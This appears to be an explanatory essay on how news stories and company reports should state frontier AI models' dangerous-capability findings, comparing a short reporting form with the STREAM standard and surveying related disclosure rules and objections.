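> Claude Opus 4.7 is about as capable as expected from the trend in Anthropic's earlier models, and two to three months behind the trend in the industry's best models. The capability scores behind this comparison do not measure whether the model could help someone cause serious harm. Anthropic judged that a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, had not crossed the company's thresholds for novel weapons or automated AI research, so Opus 4.7 probably has not crossed them either.

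### A checklist for editors

An editor with five minutes can ask six questions about a story:

1. Did the company find a dangerous ability, or could it not rule one out? The headline needs the same verb as the finding.
2. Whose scale is it? "High" and "Critical" need the company's name beside them.
3. What is the "leap" a leap from? If the answer is one earlier model, the story should name it. If the answer is the trend, the story should give months and a range.
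4. Did the company have to do this, or did it choose to?
5. Does "first" mean the first in the world, or the first from this company?
6. Who tested the model, and was it the version that people can use?

With time for only one question, ask the first. Each status has a natural verb:

| Status | Wording for a headline |
|---|---|
| Ruled out | "Tests show model cannot …" |
| Judged not crossed | "Company judges that model cannot …" |
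| Cannot be ruled out | "Company cannot rule out that model can …" |
| Judged crossed | "Company concludes that model can …" |

These proposed wordings put the uncertainty in the verb because, in non-randomised comparisons, careful headlines and main claims carried over into health news far more often than separate caveats did.

### How the form compares with STREAM

STREAM is much longer because it is for reviewers who want to judge or repeat a test. It has 28 criteria in six groups: the threat a test relates to, how its makers built and graded it, how testers brought out the model's ability, how the model performed, what they compared it with, and what the company concluded.

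For each criterion, a reviewer gives a test 1 point for meeting it fully, half a point for meeting the stated minimum and nothing for less. McCaslin and colleagues think a report must fully meet every criterion to be sufficient for independent scrutiny. But no single test has to meet all 28, because some are alternatives. For example, three criteria apply to tests graded by people and three others to tests graded by an AI model.

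The score measures only the quality of the reporting, so a company could get full marks for honestly describing a badly designed test or a very dangerous model.

For full credit, a company must say which scores would suggest that the dangerous ability is present or absent, and whether it set those ranges before the test. In an invented example from McCaslin and colleagues, a company tells an outside body beforehand that it will treat a score below 60%, the level of a science undergraduate, as strong evidence that the model lacks expert troubleshooting skill, and a higher score as only weak evidence that the model has it. If the model then scores 63%, the company has to investigate further. If the company had set the threshold after seeing the result, it could have chosen 65% and avoided the investigation.

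STREAM also requires the company to say what evidence would have changed its overall conclusion. In another example, the company lists five warning signs, such as beating the average expert on at least two benchmarks. Any three would raise the model's risk level. The company gives the list to the British and American governments' testing institutes before testing begins.

STREAM calls for a forecast of how much better users might get the model to perform over the next three to six months, but it has no criterion for where the model falls on the trend. If anyone will be able to download the model, the company must add a forecast for the next 12 to 24 months. For full credit, the company must also say when a model from the same family might reach a threshold. These forecasts would be easier to judge beside a record of past progress, so the form's first line would be a useful addition to STREAM.

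McCaslin and colleagues give a good reason to keep that line separate from the danger line. They warn of a "ratcheting" effect when testers compare a model only with other models. If each release looks only slightly better than the last, ability can reach a worrying level without any single comparison causing alarm.

### Where people have applied or extended it

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, October 2025) graded the reports on OpenAI's o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro against 23 criteria, counting each set of alternatives as one. Sixteen criteria were at least partly met by one or more reports, including eight that at least one report fully met. No report met the other seven, which included saying what evidence would have overturned the company's conclusions. All three reports came out before STREAM, so the grades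 show where companies started, not whether they have adopted it.

Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model only with other Gemini models, which amounts to something close to a trend claim. Readers could see that the model had improved, but they needed evidence about a threshold to judge whether its level was worrying. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores and found that the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three, though the experts had taken a harder version of one test.

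OpenAI's report had the opposite problem, because its scores hid progress. On a multiple-choice virology test, o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%. When the test's makers later ran the harder format they recommend, in which a model has to pick out every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier format may have been close to saturation. A writer with only the first pair of scores would have reported no improvement in virology.

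McCaslin and colleagues expected that extending STREAM to hacking or AI self-improvement would be fairly easy, but no official version for either seems to have appeared by December 2026. Other groups have worked on neighbouring problems:

- *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) covers trials with human participants, which STREAM treats only in outline. It avoids "uplift" as a main term, partly because the word implies an improvement that the evidence does not always support. "Biologists with the model made fewer errors" is a safer phrase for a news story.
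- The NTI group plans to define what a biological test report must include for others to reproduce or validate the result. Where the evidence supports comparing models only on a task, and not on risk, the group will say so.
- *Frontier Lag* (2026) proposes VERSIO-AI, a checklist for published claims about AI capabilities in any academic field.
- Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025), in *EvalCards*, propose a format for short summaries of test results.
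- *Evaluation Cards* (2026) describes a working tool that gathers 101,843 results from 5,816 models and has separate views for researchers and other readers. A collection of that size could help people check the trend line for themselves.

### What companies have to publish

Current rules cover parts of the danger line. None of them appears to require a company to report a model's position on the trend.

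A company can show that it complies with the EU's AI Act by signing a code of practice. Stelling and colleagues explain that signatories must give their safety frameworks to the EU's AI Office. But the code calls for them to publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

California's SB 53 goes further by requiring large developers to publish their frameworks and to cover models they use only internally. As passed in 2025, it also requires them to publish a report with each new frontier model, including a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks and how much outside evaluators took part. That covers much of lines 2 and 5. But the law doesn't prescribe a common set of statuses, and Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what would count as violating a framework.

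The newest federal commitments are voluntary. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. The accord covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up part of the terms as "police yourselves".

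Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reported that in December the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month and set January dates for control standards and board reviews. The auditors could make threshold claims more reliable, but the commitments do not appear to require anyone to publish their findings. That may change, since Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering making the agreement binding.

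### Objections to the form

Most readers will never look at a table like the ones above, and many will read only a headline, so the form is for the people who write and edit the story. It is useful only if the headline uses the right verb. A company that published a completed form but announced a "terrifying leap" on social media would not have made its claims any clearer.

Companies grade themselves, which is a harder problem. Stelling and colleagues found that seven of twelve company frameworks scored zero on the involvement of internal auditors, and most had no dedicated executive for risk. The danger line records who made each judgement so that readers can see how much of a claim rests on the company's word, though the form can't correct a false finding. Outside testers help most when they can publish their own reports. SecureBio has released reports separately from the developers whose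 models it tested, and plans to keep doing so when transparency requires it.

Fixed statuses can also be gamed. A company could put every model under "cannot be ruled out", which is almost impossible to prove wrong. The best defence is for the company to say in advance what results would change its conclusion. If it could not name any, the status would not depend on evidence. STREAM requires the report to name such results and, for full credit, to state whether the company registered them beforehand, but it does not require advance registration. Reed and colleagues accept that companies may need to weigh the evidence as a whole, so they ask for an indicative list, not a binding rule. A company could still rewrite the threshold itself. If it quotes the wording each time, readers can detect such a change, but only by comparing the old form with the new one.

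Some details could help attackers, such as the steps of a dangerous procedure or the name of a product with an unrepaired flaw, but the form requires neither. *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, sorts information about biological tests into three levels. Under this scheme, companies can publish the models tested, the main findings and the limits of a study. They should share fully specified threat models only within trusted networks, and keep a model's specific vulnerabilities private. Almost everything in the form belongs in the public tier, except that the description of who could do what harm has to stay general. If evidence is too sensitive to publish, STREAM lets a company show it to an independent body and publish that body's statement about it.

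The last objection is that separating the claims could weaken a justified warning. A reader who learns that GPT-6 Astra was on trend may stop worrying before reaching the finding that it can build attacks on well-protected systems. This could happen, and nobody has tested how often it does. But a news story doesn't have to follow the order of the form. When a company has concluded that a model is dangerous, that conclusion should come first, and the trend can come later or be left out. "OpenAI concludes that its new model can hack well-protected systems on its own" is an alarming headline without any claim about a leap. It is also harder to dismiss, because showing that progress was steady doesn't refute it.
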